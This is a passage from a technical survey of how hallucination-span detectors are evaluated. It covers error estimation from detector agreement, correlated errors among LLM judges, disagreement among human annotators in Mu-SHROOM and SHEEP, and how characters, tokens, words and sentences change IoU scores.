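If every pair agrees on 82% of words, each bracket on the right is 0.64, so the whole right side is 0.64. Then 1 − 2e_A is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the error rate is either 0.1 or 0.9. The agreement rates are consistent with both, because detectors that reversed all their answers would agree just as often. Platanios and colleagues rule out 0.9 by assuming that every detector does better than chance. The method can also rank detectors with different error rates. For example, agreement rates of 0.74 for A and B, 0.66 for A and C, and 0.62 for B and C give error rates of 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

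### Why IoU can't replace plain agreement

Unlike IoU, the agreement rate in these equations includes words that neither detector flags. Suppose 5% of the words in a text are hallucinated, and two detectors each make independent mistakes on 10% of words, whether sound or hallucinated. They agree on 82% of words, but their IoU is only 0.22. If half the words were hallucinated, they would still agree on 82%, but their IoU would be 0.69. Someone who knows the shares of text that the detectors flag, p and q, can recover plain agreement from the IoU:

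agreement = 1 − (p + q)(1 − J) / (1 + J)

An error rate of 0.1 is also worse than it sounds. In the text with 5% hallucinated words, such a detector has an IoU of only 0.31 with the truth, and a detector that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 0.05. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to the agreement-rate method for a related reason, that a single rate combines mistakes on positive and negative items. Combining them can bias the estimate. Suppose 10% of words are hallucinated, and three detectors each miss half of them and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. Each detector's true error rate is 0.068. Even if the detectors make both kinds of mistake independently of one another, the formula gives 0.045, because their mistakes are concentrated on the hallucinated words.

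Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, avoid the blending by giving each observer separate error rates for each true category. Their method was designed for patient records. Applied to detectors, it would start from a guess about which words are hallucinated, such as the majority vote. It would then calculate how often each detector misses errors and raises false alarms if that guess is right, use those rates to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. The method again needs at least three detectors. Walter and Irwig explain that with two observers there are five unknowns but only three independent counts, while with three observers there are seven of each.

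Walter and Irwig apply the same model to three radiologists who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. Positive readings were rare, as flagged words usually are. The published counts imply that any two radiologists agreed on 93% to 96% of the men, but that the IoU of their positive readings was only 0.29 to 0.44. The agreement-rate formula gives the first radiologist an error rate of about 2%. The model with separate rates estimates that this radiologist raised false alarms for 1% of healthy men but missed 24% of the affected ones. The overall error rate is still low because only about 5% of the men were affected.

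The second radiologist's results were worse, with 36% of affected men missed. Walter and Irwig point out that this radiologist may have been less accurate or may have used a different diagnostic strategy. A third possibility is that the other two radiologists made the same mistakes. The same three explanations would be possible if agreement data made one of three hallucination detectors look worse than the others.

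### Shared errors make the estimates too favourable

Both methods assume some form of independence, so if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the estimated error rates will usually be too low. For example, if each pair among three detectors agrees on 82% of words, each detector is the odd one out on 9% of words. If the majority is always right, each detector's error rate is 0.09. Assuming independence raises the estimate to 0.10 because the majority is sometimes wrong, but we can't tell from the agreement rates how often that actually happens.

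Now suppose each detector is wrong on 20% of words and any two are wrong together on 11%. Any two then agree on a fraction 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.11 of words, which is again 0.82, so the formula still gives an error rate of 0.1, half the true rate. It would also give 0.1 if each were wrong on 40% of words and any two were wrong together on 31%. Three copies of the same detector always agree, so the estimate is 0 however often the detector is wrong.

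Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the part of joint error due to chance from the part due to correlation. The same formula applies here:

e_AB = e_A e_B + ρ √(e_A(1 − e_A) e_B(1 − e_B))

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' mistakes. In the example with 20% errors, the chance part is 0.04, and a correlation of about 0.44 supplies the other 0.07. So a moderate correlation is enough to halve the estimate.

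Independent errors are hard to achieve, even when designers aim for them. Platanios and colleagues tested classifiers that decide whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" names a river. The classifiers used different kinds of evidence to make their errors independent, but the rate of joint errors still differed from the rate predicted under independence by about eight times the predicted rate, on average. Assuming independence among three of the classifiers gave error-rate estimates that were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. A relaxed method, which finds the least dependent errors that fit the observed agreement, reduced the average error to 0.5 points with four classifiers. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, its estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The relaxed method seems useful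 when errors are nearly independent, but it would assign an error rate of zero to a set of identical detectors.

Language models are a hard case for all these methods because their errors often coincide. For example, in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), when the nine judges were unanimous on one dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested Dawid and Skene's method on models judging whether claims are true. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so their shared error rate should not exceed the lower of their estimated error rates. On claims about film reviews, the measured shared error rate exceeded this limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models. On short factual statements, where shared errors were rare, it did so in only 9 of 105 pairs.

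### What contradictions can prove

Logical contradictions can reveal some errors even when systems' errors are not independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that nothing is both a city and an animal, so a system that assigns a phrase to both categories must have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of models. They give both models two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same error, even if we don't know which statement is false. The same test would work for hallucination detectors. If neither detector flags either statement, both have missed the same error.

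The test gives a minimum for shared errors. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one, so the test proves 6 shared errors and misses 4. In their experiments, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test proved between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in model outputs, depending on the dataset. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot raise this minimum without further assumptions. Two detectors that both pass the false statement and flag the true one are consistent, so without labels they cannot be distinguished from two detectors that are right.

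## Overlap between human annotators

Labels for hallucinated spans usually come from people, who often disagree about what to mark. Mu-SHROOM, the contest in 14 languages, published each annotator's marks as well as the combined labels, so readers can measure how much the annotators disagreed. A newer dataset, SHEEP, does the same for errors in answers about images.

### How the Mu-SHROOM annotators worked

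Vázquez and colleagues built the Mu-SHROOM dataset from Wikipedia. For most languages, an organiser who knew the language chose 200 pages and wrote one question about each that had a definite answer, such as a name or a number. The organisers collected answers from 38 open-weight models in all and picked one answer per question to annotate. They looked for fluent answers that seemed to contain a hallucination, so errors are probably more common in the dataset than in ordinary model output.

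Annotators saw the question, the answer and the Wikipedia page, and highlighted whatever the page didn't support. Their guidelines were to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to prefer content words, such as nouns and verbs, over function words. At least three people annotated each answer, and in most languages the same three people annotated every answer.

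These instructions leave room for disagreement. If an answer gives 1876 for a birth in 1867, the smallest correction changes only the last two digits, but an annotator might reasonably mark the whole year. Two annotators who choose differently have an IoU of 0.5, even though both found the error. Annotators may also disagree about true statements that the page doesn't mention, because the page doesn't support them but they don't need correcting.

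| Language | Annotators per answer | Reported agreement on the test set | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 11 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Spanish | 6 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | up to 6 | 0.58 | 0.17 or more |
| Czech | 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Italian | 3 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

The other nine languages fall between Czech and Italian. The English average of eleven sets of marks per answer comes from Belikova and Rykov, who counted 1,665 sets on 154 test answers.

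### An agreement figure that depends on the number of annotators

The agreement figures in the table are not ordinary IoUs but averages of each annotator's share of the pooled marks:

agreement = (1/n) × Σ |C_i| / |C_all|

where n is the number of annotators, C_i is the set of characters that annotator i marked, and C_all is the set that at least one annotator marked. Everything in C_i also belongs to C_all, so each ratio in the sum is an ordinary IoU between one annotator and the pooled marks of the group. The pool includes the annotator's own marks, which is why the average can't fall to 0.

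With two annotators, A and B, adding |A| to |B| counts the shared characters twice, so |A| + |B| = |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|. Dividing both sides by 2|A ∪ B| gives

agreement = (1 + IoU) / 2

Two annotators who mark no characters in common therefore get 0.5. For n annotators, the lowest possible score is 1/n, because every character in the pool has been marked by at least one annotator.

The number of annotators affects the formula's result even when that result is well above the floor. Suppose every annotator marks the same 6-character word, plus 4 other characters that nobody else marks. Any two annotators share 6 of the 14 characters they mark between them, so their IoU is always 0.43. But the formula gives 10/14 (0.71) for two annotators, 10/18 (0.56) for three, and 10/50 (0.20) for eleven. Rescaling the results so that the floor becomes 0 helps only a little, because the values are then 0.43,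 0.33 and 0.12.

The same thing happens with real annotators. If we remove one at random, the expected amount of text per annotator stays the same, while the pool shrinks or stays the same. On average, then, agreement can only rise or stay level as the group gets smaller. Taking this down to groups of two gives a lower limit:

mean pairwise IoU ≥ 2 × agreement − 1

For Italian, the lower limit on pairwise agreement is 0.75. The Italian pairwise figure could therefore be 0.77, the same as Rykov and colleagues' average between pairs of PsiloQA annotators, so the published Italian 0.87 doesn't show that the Italian annotators agreed more. For English, the limit is below 0, so the published 0.49 gives almost no information about how well two English annotators would agree.

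Vázquez and colleagues tested the effect of group size by drawing smaller groups of annotators at random for English, Spanish and Chinese, 100 times each. Agreement rose as the groups got smaller, but they report that group size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. They suggest that working conditions may matter, or that hallucinations in languages with more training data may differ in some way. For English and Chinese, a large pool of people each annotated about 20 answers, without the briefing session that the organisers held for the other languages. But the lack of a briefing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Spanish annotators were briefed and still agreed less than the Chinese annotators.

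Some of the disagreement is about boundaries. Belikova and Rykov examined 6,280 pairs of English annotations in which both people had marked something but not exactly the same text. In 22% of the pairs, one person's marks lay inside the other's and formed the same number of separate spans, so the two had found the same places and differed only in how much text to mark.

### A team that re-annotated the English answers

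In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) marked the English validation set themselves and compared their marks with the official majority labels. The team members' average IoU was 0.43, with individual scores from 0.37 to 0.48, while their best system scored 0.57. They concluded that a prompted model with good retrieved context can detect hallucinations more accurately than humans.

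I don't think the comparison supports such a general claim.

Huang and colleagues point out that the team members lacked the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines. The team had also optimised the system's prompt against official labels, an advantage the human re-annotators didn't have. People who worked under the official conditions seem to do better. Belikova and Rykov compared each English test annotator with the majority of the others and found an average IoU of 0.56. This is close to the system's 0.57, but the two figures come from different answers, so the comparison is only rough.

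Huang and colleagues also write that their best annotator did worse than all their systems, but their own results contradict this: two versions that checked facts against a knowledge graph scored only 0.22 and 0.23 on the validation set. The team inspected these versions and found that they identified false facts reasonably well but were very unreliable at locating them in the answer. It is therefore possible to recognize false facts fairly well and still have a low IoU with the official labels, and this may be true of the human re-annotators.

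The team's remedy was a new measure, MaxIoU, which compares a detector with each annotator separately and keeps the best result:

MaxIoU = max over i of |A ∩ B_i| / |A ∪ B_i|

Here A is the detector's mask and B_i is annotator i's mask. A detector no longer loses points for choosing one reasonable boundary over another if at least one annotator chose the same boundary.

A drawback of MaxIoU is that a detector can score well by agreeing with a single eccentric annotator. In the Marie Curie example, suppose one annotator marks "Vienna" and another marks the whole sentence. Detector A, which flags only the city, and detector C, which flags everything, would both get a MaxIoU of 1, although their IoU with each other is 0.15. Extra annotators can raise the score but never lower it, so it is easier to score well on an English answer with eleven annotators than on an Italian one with three. The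 team's prompts reached an IoU of 0.60 on the English test set whether it optimised them for MaxIoU or for ordinary IoU.

### Agreement about errors in image descriptions

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers, in Chinese, English, French and Italian, to questions about images. Five vision-and-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers. The paper calls the other 1,600 human-written. People wrote 400 of these, with deliberate mistakes, and software translated each one into the other three languages. People then checked the translations and corrected any errors. Three annotators marked spans in each answer, following guidelines much like Mu-SHROOM's, and gave every span one of five labels, such as invention or miscounting.

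One French answer describes a black sheep as grazing. All three annotators marked an invention, meaning something that isn't in the image, but they marked different amounts of text. One highlighted four phrases totalling 90 characters, another two longer stretches totalling 111, and the third the entire answer of 168. Their pairwise IoUs are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66, an average of 0.59. The Mu-SHROOM formula would give 0.73 for the same marks.

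Mickus and colleagues measured three kinds of agreement. Presence agreement is about whether an answer contains any hallucination, and label agreement is about the type of error. Both use versions of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Span agreement is the average pairwise IoU, so it isn't comparable with the Mu-SHROOM figures.

| Answers | Presence agreement | Label agreement where all annotators saw a hallucination |
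|---|---|---|
| Model-written, random choice | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model-written, pre-selected by a judge | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Span agreement on the pre-selected answers was 0.42, or 0.31 if overlapping marks counted only when their labels matched. Across all the model-written answers, it ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese.

Annotators disagreed about whether to mark anything at all, not only about span boundaries. With two possible verdicts, the presence version of alpha equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that disagree. It is 0.47 for model-written answers in English, so about 27% of pairs disagreed. When three annotators split, two of their three pairs disagree, so the annotators split on about 40% of answers. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), a contest entry, reports that 75% of the English training answers have at least one marked span. Together,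 these figures imply that all three annotators marked something in roughly 35% of answers, one or two did in 40%, and none did in 25%.

Annotators agreed most on the human-written answers. The same group of people annotated all the material, so the difference must come mainly from the texts. The writers had to include one type of mistake per answer, make it discoverable from the image, and keep everything else coherent, which probably made the mistakes easier to find. A judge model's error type also matched at least one annotator's in 66% of human-written answers, compared with 46% to 57% for the five models' answers. High human agreement on a benchmark may therefore reflect obvious errors rather than especially careful annotators.

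*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) counted marks on individual characters and found much less agreement. In each language, 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. These shares would give a score between 0.38 and 0.47 on the Mu-SHROOM formula, not far above its minimum of 0.33. Long passages strongly affect this count, because the 10% of responses with the most errors contain over half of all marked characters. One annotator who highlights a whole paragraph can therefore outweigh many responses on which all three agree.

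Ehsan and colleagues also describe what the annotators disagreed about. Some marked a misidentified object along with its correct details, while others marked only the object. Some marked a correct guess at where a photograph was taken, because the image alone couldn't confirm it.

### Is human disagreement a ceiling for detectors?

Ehsan and colleagues call this disagreement a practical upper bound on detector performance, but the actual bound is higher than the agreement between annotators. In the earlier example, all the annotators mark the same 6-character word, and each also marks 4 characters that no one else marks. Their pairwise IoU is 0.43, but a detector that flags only the shared word has an IoU of 0.60 with each of them.

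A detector's average IoU with the individual annotators can be at most (1 + m) / 2, where m is the annotators' mean pairwise IoU. This follows from the sum bound from the triangle inequality, with the detector's mask in place of T. On SHEEP's pre-selected answers, where annotators have a pairwise IoU of 0.42, no detector could average more than 0.71.

This limit disappears if the reference pools the annotators' marks, because the pooled mask is a single set of characters that a detector could in principle match exactly. The detector that flags only the shared word would score 1 against a majority of three or more annotators, while each annotator would score 0.60. So it is not surprising that the best English system in Mu-SHROOM scored 0.65, above the 0.56 of a typical annotator. The system matched the consensus more closely than most individuals do, but this doesn't show that it had more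 factual knowledge.

Disagreement also explains only a modest part of the variation in detectors' scores. Vázquez and colleagues correlated annotator agreement on each answer with the IoU that systems achieved on it. The correlation was positive in all 14 languages, ranging from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese. The true relationship may be stronger, since three annotators give only a rough estimate of how contentious an answer is, but systems evidently fail on many answers for other reasons.

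### Noise to average out, or information to keep?

Mu-SHROOM treats disagreement as noise when it calculates IoU, counting a character as hallucinated only if more than half of the annotators marked it. This makes sense if annotators share a definition of hallucination and make different mistakes in applying it. It works less well if their definitions differ. If some mark false statements and others mark unverifiable ones, the result depends on how many of each the organisers recruited. Voting by character can also create spans that no annotator chose. In the black sheep example, the majority mask has 127 characters, while the annotators marked 90, 111 and 168.

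For SHROOM-Visions, which uses SHEEP, Vázquez and colleagues instead count a character if at least one annotator marked it. If 80% to 86% of the marked characters in the pool were marked by only one annotator, a majority rule would keep the other 14% to 20%. Every character the majority rule keeps is also in the larger reference, so the IoU between the two references, pooled over all responses, would be 0.14 to 0.20. A detector that matched the majority reference exactly would get that score under the contest's rule.

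Both contests also report the correlation between a detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked that character. A detector therefore scores higher if it gives intermediate probabilities to text the annotators disagreed on. This is useful if the text really is ambiguous, as with the photograph's location, but less so if one annotator highlights too much, because the detector then scores higher by predicting that person's habits.

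Ehsan and colleagues offer some evidence that the disagreement has a pattern, and conclude that it tracks disagreement among models. They ran five judge models and counted how many flagged each character. On average, 0.11 annotators marked the characters that no judge flagged, and the average rose with each additional judge, to 2.07 for characters that all five flagged. But the same trend would appear if annotators made random slips, since people and models both tend to mark obvious errors. Four of the five judges had also trained on marks from the same dataset, so some resemblance is likely.

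Researchers don't have to settle the question in advance with either dataset, because both include each annotator's marks. They can compare a detector's average IoU with the individual annotators to the annotators' average IoU with one another, using the same answers and the same averaging method. If the detector's average is lower, it agrees with the annotators less than they agree with each other, and human disagreement alone can't explain its errors.

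## Characters, tokens, entities and sentences: how the unit changes the score

Mu-SHROOM and SHEEP record human annotations as character positions, but few detectors work in characters. Computing an IoU between two detectors requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the score for the same flags from 0 to 1.

### Native units and projection

| Detector family | What it returns | How researchers get positions in the text |
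|---|---|---|
| Judge | Quoted strings, tags or numbers | Look them up in the answer |
| Token classifier | A probability for each token | Use the start and end of each token |
| Probe | A probability for each token of the model it reads | Use the start and end of each token |
| Uncertainty method | A score for each token | The same, often after grouping tokens into words |
| Sentence-level checker | A verdict on each sentence or claim | Flag the whole sentence, or ask a language model to find the words |

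Projecting flags onto a coarser unit requires a rule for units that are only partly flagged. *SHAM-Bench* uses any-overlap, so a token or sentence counts as flagged if a flagged span covers at least one of its characters. Projecting onto a finer unit needs no such rule, but it makes the flags look more precise than the detector's output. A checker that rejects the Marie Curie sentence is scored as detector C, with 39 flagged characters, although it only classified the sentence as containing an error.

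Huang and colleagues tried three ways of mapping a detected error to a character span on the English Mu-SHROOM test set, using context retrieved with the question. When a model quoted the false text and software searched for the quotation, the IoU was 0.56. When a model rewrote the answer with as few changes as possible and software marked the words it had deleted or replaced, the IoU was 0.53. When they asked a model to locate each false fact, the unreliable step in their knowledge-graph versions, the IoU was 0.22. The three systems also detected errors differently, so the mapping doesn't explain all of the difference in scores. The rewriting method misses errors whose correction only adds words, because such a correction leaves nothing in the original answer to mark.

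### The Curie sentence in other units

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867." has eight words and three entities (Marie Curie, Vienna and 1867). Detector A flagged "Vienna", B flagged "born in Vienna", C flagged the whole sentence and D flagged "1867".

| Pair | Characters | Words | Entities | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
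| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Moving from characters to words lowers the score for A and B because "in" now counts as much as "Vienna". Word IoU is lower than character IoU when the shared words are longer on average than the other flagged words, and higher when they are shorter.

Scoring by entity suits this example because A and B found the same wrong city, and the entity score ignores B's extra words. But it only works for errors in a name, date or number. If the sentence said that Curie "died" in the city where she was born, the error would be in the verb, and an entity score could not count it.

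When the unit is the sentence, A and D agree perfectly, although A flagged an incorrect city and D flagged a correct year. Coarse units hide such disagreements, but fine units make A and B look far apart when they differ only in how much of a phrase to flag. The problem with sentence scoring is worst for short responses, because in a long answer the city and the year might be in different sentences, and the score would then separate A from D.

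Scoring by sentence also makes chance agreement much more likely. Suppose two detectors each flag 10% of words at random in a long text with 20-word sentences. Their expected IoU in words is about 0.05. But each detector flags at least one word in 88% of the sentences, so under any-overlap their expected IoU in sentences is about 0.78. If the flags come in runs of five words, they fall in fewer sentences and the sentence IoU drops to about 0.24, which is still several times the word-level value.

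### Spaces, numbers and names

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, needs a way to represent spaces. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenisers affect language models, notes that one common type of tokeniser marks the pieces that continue a word, while another marks the whitespace. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) describes how, in many vocabularies, a token that starts a word includes the space before it.

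If a token classifier with such a vocabulary flags the token for "Vienna", its span runs from position 23 to 30 and has 7 characters, including the space. Detector A's span has 6, so their IoU is 6/7, or 0.86, although both flagged the same word. The loss is larger for short words (2/3, or 0.67, for "in") and smaller for long spans (14/15, or 0.93, for "born in Vienna"). Trimming spaces from the ends of every span removes this loss.

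Some tokenisers drop spaces, which causes the opposite problem. If software marks the three words of "born in Vienna" separately, it misses the two spaces between them, and the IoU with B's span is 12/14, again 0.86. Joining neighbouring tokens into one span, as *LettuceDetect* does, restores the spaces.

Leading spaces can also affect which word an uncertainty method flags. The end of a word is only visible in a model's output once the next token starts with a space, so the probability that the word ends is counted as part of the next word's probability. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* proves that the usual way of calculating word probabilities can make them add up to more than 1, and that it assigns some of the surprise to the wrong word. A detector that flags surprising words could therefore flag the word next to the right one, though the paper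 doesn't test hallucination detectors.

The effect is larger for numbers and names, because tokenisers often split them. Suppose an answer gives Curie's birth year as 1876. One tokeniser splits the year into "187" and "6", another into "18" and "76". Two probes, one for each tokeniser, that flag only the last token will flag 1 and 2 characters, so their IoU is 0.5 even though they behave identically. Against a judge that flags the whole year, they score 0.25 and 0.5.

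Token counts also change how much each error weighs. If two detectors flag "Vienna" and one also flags "1867", their IoU is 0.60 in characters (6/10) and 0.50 in words (1/2). If the tokeniser keeps "Vienna" whole but splits numbers into single digits, their IoU in tokens is 0.20 (1/5).

How often two tokenisers disagree depends on the pair. *TiTok* (2025), which transfers token scores from one model to another, aligned the tokens of Mistral 7B with those of Llama 3 8B. One-to-one matches made up 50% of the alignments on one set of tasks and 78% on another. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports better compatibility between the Qwen and Llama families, with a Jaccard index of 0.643 and an exact-match rate of 0.925, but poor compatibility between Mistral-7B, with its 32,000-token vocabulary, and models with vocabularies of 131,000 or more. Two detectors built on recent models with large vocabularies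 may therefore share most token boundaries, but a detector built on an older model may not share as many with them.

### Four rules for joining tokens into words

Words are a sensible common unit for detectors with different tokenisers, but researchers combine the tokens of a word in different ways. The table shows four rules, each with a cut-off of 0.5, applied to a name split into three tokens.

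| Scores of the three tokens | Any token | Majority | Mean | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | flagged | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | flagged | flagged | flagged | not flagged |

All four are in use in some form. *Ask a Local* takes the highest score in each word, which amounts to the "any token" rule. Its reasoning is that the first piece of a word is usually the surprising one, since the rest is easy to guess from it. Averaging would understate surprise for models that split words into many pieces. Obeso and colleagues also take the highest score, but for whole entities.

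Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, use the majority rule, and Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, use the mean. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, use the strictest rule, under which their detector flags a word only if it has flagged every token in it. In their training data, by contrast, a phrase counts as hallucinated if even one character in it is. Even with the strict rule, the detector flagged too much on RAGTruth's question-answering examples, where its recall was 83% but its precision was only 41%.

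The rules also differ in how they treat long and rare words. Suppose each token has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged, independently of the others. A one-token word has a 10% chance of a false flag under every rule. For a three-token word, the chance is 27% if one flagged token is enough, 3% if a majority must be flagged, and 0.1% if all must be. Tokenisers split names and technical terms more than common words, so the first rule would produce extra false alarms on names and the last extra misses. In practice, flags on tokens in the same word are not independent, which makes the differences smaller.

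Wastl and colleagues measured how word-level projection changes a detector's character IoU. They compared each answer with several alternative answers, flagged the tokens that didn't match, and calculated the IoU with the human labels before and after joining tokens into words.

| Language | IoU from token labels | IoU from word labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.464 | 0.524 |
| English | 0.235 | 0.258 |
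| Chinese | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| Finnish | 0.520 | 0.505 |
| Italian | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| Average of ten languages | 0.395 | 0.404 |

Using words instead of tokens raised scores in six languages and lowered them in four. Hindi contributed about 70% of the net gain, and without it the average improvement would be 0.003. The validation set had only about 50 answers per language, and the team used half of them to choose cut-offs, so the small differences could easily be noise. For this detector, words were at best slightly better than tokens on average.

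Shi and colleagues chose words as the unit because the answers about images in their dataset come from six models with different tokenisers. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus, marked the hallucinated words in each answer and chose identical sets of words in 83% of cases. That is high, but both models saw a reference answer, and the marked answers average only nine words. More than 40% of the answers in the benchmark contain no hallucinated words, so in many of the identical cases both models probably marked nothing. The researchers also removed 177 answers (0.2% of the total) with long passages in which they couldn't tie the error to individual words. Longer responses would probably contain more such passages.

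The comparison also needs a rule for punctuation. If one detector flags "1867" and another flags "1867." with the full stop, their IoU is 0.8 in characters. It is 0.5 in tokens if the year is one token and the full stop another. It is 1 in words if the software splits text only at spaces, because the full stop is part of the word.

### When a judge gives the wrong position

Judges avoid most tokeniser problems because they return text instead of scores, but that text still has to be located in the answer. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. The model can copy the full text with tags around the relevant parts, quote only those parts, or give their start and end positions as numbers.

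When Llama-3.3-70B marked names of people, places and organisations, its F1 was 82.8 out of 100 with tags and 81.7 with quotations, but only 27.7 with character positions. Language models process text as tokens and have no direct access to character counts. Inserting position numbers into the input raised the character-position score to 70.0.

In one example, Gemma-4-31B checked a Czech translation for errors. With the numbers inserted, it marked "budete letět," at positions 253 to 266. Without them, it gave 247 to 261, which starts in the middle of the previous word and ends one letter into "letět". The two spans have an IoU of 8/19, or 0.42, and a reader who saw only that figure might assume that two detectors genuinely disagreed about the phrase.

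Quoting fails when the model changes the text as it copies. Semin and colleagues note that language models correct typos, change capitalization and even repair factual errors. These factual repairs are especially awkward for hallucination detection, because if a judge quotes "born in Warsaw" from a sentence that says "born in Vienna", software will find no match and a correctly detected error will be missing from the mask. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use another model to restore such quotations to the original wording, which succeeded in 98% of cases on average. Semin and colleagues instead restrict the judge's output to strings that appear in the input.

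Neither method identifies which copy of a repeated string the judge flagged. "In" appears twice in the Curie sentence, and a simple search would always find the one before "Vienna". Semin and colleagues tested this with random word sequences in which only some copies of a pattern were correct. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to specify the occurrence raised its F1 from 48.5 to 86.5. They found little benefit on named entities and translation errors, where most marked strings appear once. None of their four tasks was hallucination detection, but the mechanical problems should occur there too, since hallucination judges use the same output formats.

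### Chinese and other scripts

The same boundary error lowers the score more in a compact script. "Vienna" is three characters in Chinese (维也纳), so flagging one extra character lowers a perfect IoU to 3/4 (0.75), compared with 6/7 (0.86) in English. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a word-level score depends on segmentation software, and two programs may divide the same sentence differently. Byte-level tokenisers can split a single Chinese character, so a flagged token may not correspond to a whole character.

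Some detectors have done poorly on Chinese answers in Mu-SHROOM. *Ask a Local* scored 0.126 in Chinese, about half its next-lowest result, and 0.417 in Italian. Huang and colleagues' best system scored 0.47 in Chinese and 0.79 in Italian. They suspect that the Chinese data were complex and that their models knew too little about the topics in Chinese.

The script is probably not the main cause. One detector from Wastl and colleagues, which compares the answer with alternatives written by GPT-4o mini, scored higher in Chinese (0.479) than in English (0.441), using word-level labels in both. This result needs caution because the annotators had marked nearly half the Chinese text, so flagging every character would have scored 0.477. None of these teams re-scored the same Chinese flags in a different unit, which would isolate the effect of the script.

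### SHAM-Bench: the same detectors in tokens and sentences

*SHAM-Bench* scores the same detectors in both tokens and sentences, which allows a more direct comparison of the units. It contains 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets, covering six tasks: open questions, questions about a given passage, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. The overall scores below average the six task scores.

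| Detector | Type | Token F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | fine-tuned Llama 2 that quotes errors | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini | prompted judge | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| *LettuceDetect* | token classifier | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | fine-tuned Llama 2 that rewrites the answer with marks | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA model | token classifier | 0.239 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck | sentence-level checker | none | 0.632 |
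| AlignScore | sentence-level checker | none | 0.595 |

The RAGTruth model scores higher than GPT-5-mini overall when measured in tokens, but lower when measured in sentences. The winner of each individual task is the same in both units. The RAGTruth model wins on passage questions and structured data, by nearly the same margins in tokens and sentences. Those two tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth examples, the kind of data it was trained on. GPT-5-mini wins the other four tasks, and its lead is considerably larger in sentences. In translation, for example, its lead grows from 0.037 in tokens to 0.252 in sentences.

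One likely reason is that the translations are short, averaging 27.5 words. Many are probably a single sentence, in which case a sentence score mostly measures whether the detector flagged anything. The effect is even clearer for the PsiloQA model on one older set of summaries, which average about 20 words. The model flags nearly every example, and because 91% of the summaries contain an annotated hallucination, it gets the highest sentence F1 of all seven detectors (0.906).

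Changing the prompt can also affect the score in one unit but not the other. When the researchers used software to optimise GPT-5-mini's prompt on a few examples, the model's token F1 on the English Mu-SHROOM data fell from 0.642 to 0.520, while its sentence F1 hardly changed (0.944 to 0.943). Token precision dropped from 0.55 to 0.41, so the new prompt evidently made the model flag more text in sentences it was already flagging. Letting the model reason before answering, by contrast, raised its overall score in both units, from 0.425 to 0.498 in tokens and from 0.641 to 0.691 in sentences.

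The averaging method also has a large effect on the score. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.67 on examples without annotated hallucinations, which is possible only if a detector earns credit for flagging nothing in a clean example. Most RAGTruth text is clean, so this credit favours detectors that flag little. *SHAM-Bench* reports a token F1 of 0.833 for *LettuceDetect* on RAGTruth's passage questions. Yamada and Arase trained the same kind of detector and got 0.644 when they calculated F1 from overall precision and recall in characters. Their training differed somewhat, but the credit for clean examples probably explains more of the gap than the switch from tokens to characters.

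### What the audit of GPT-5-mini found

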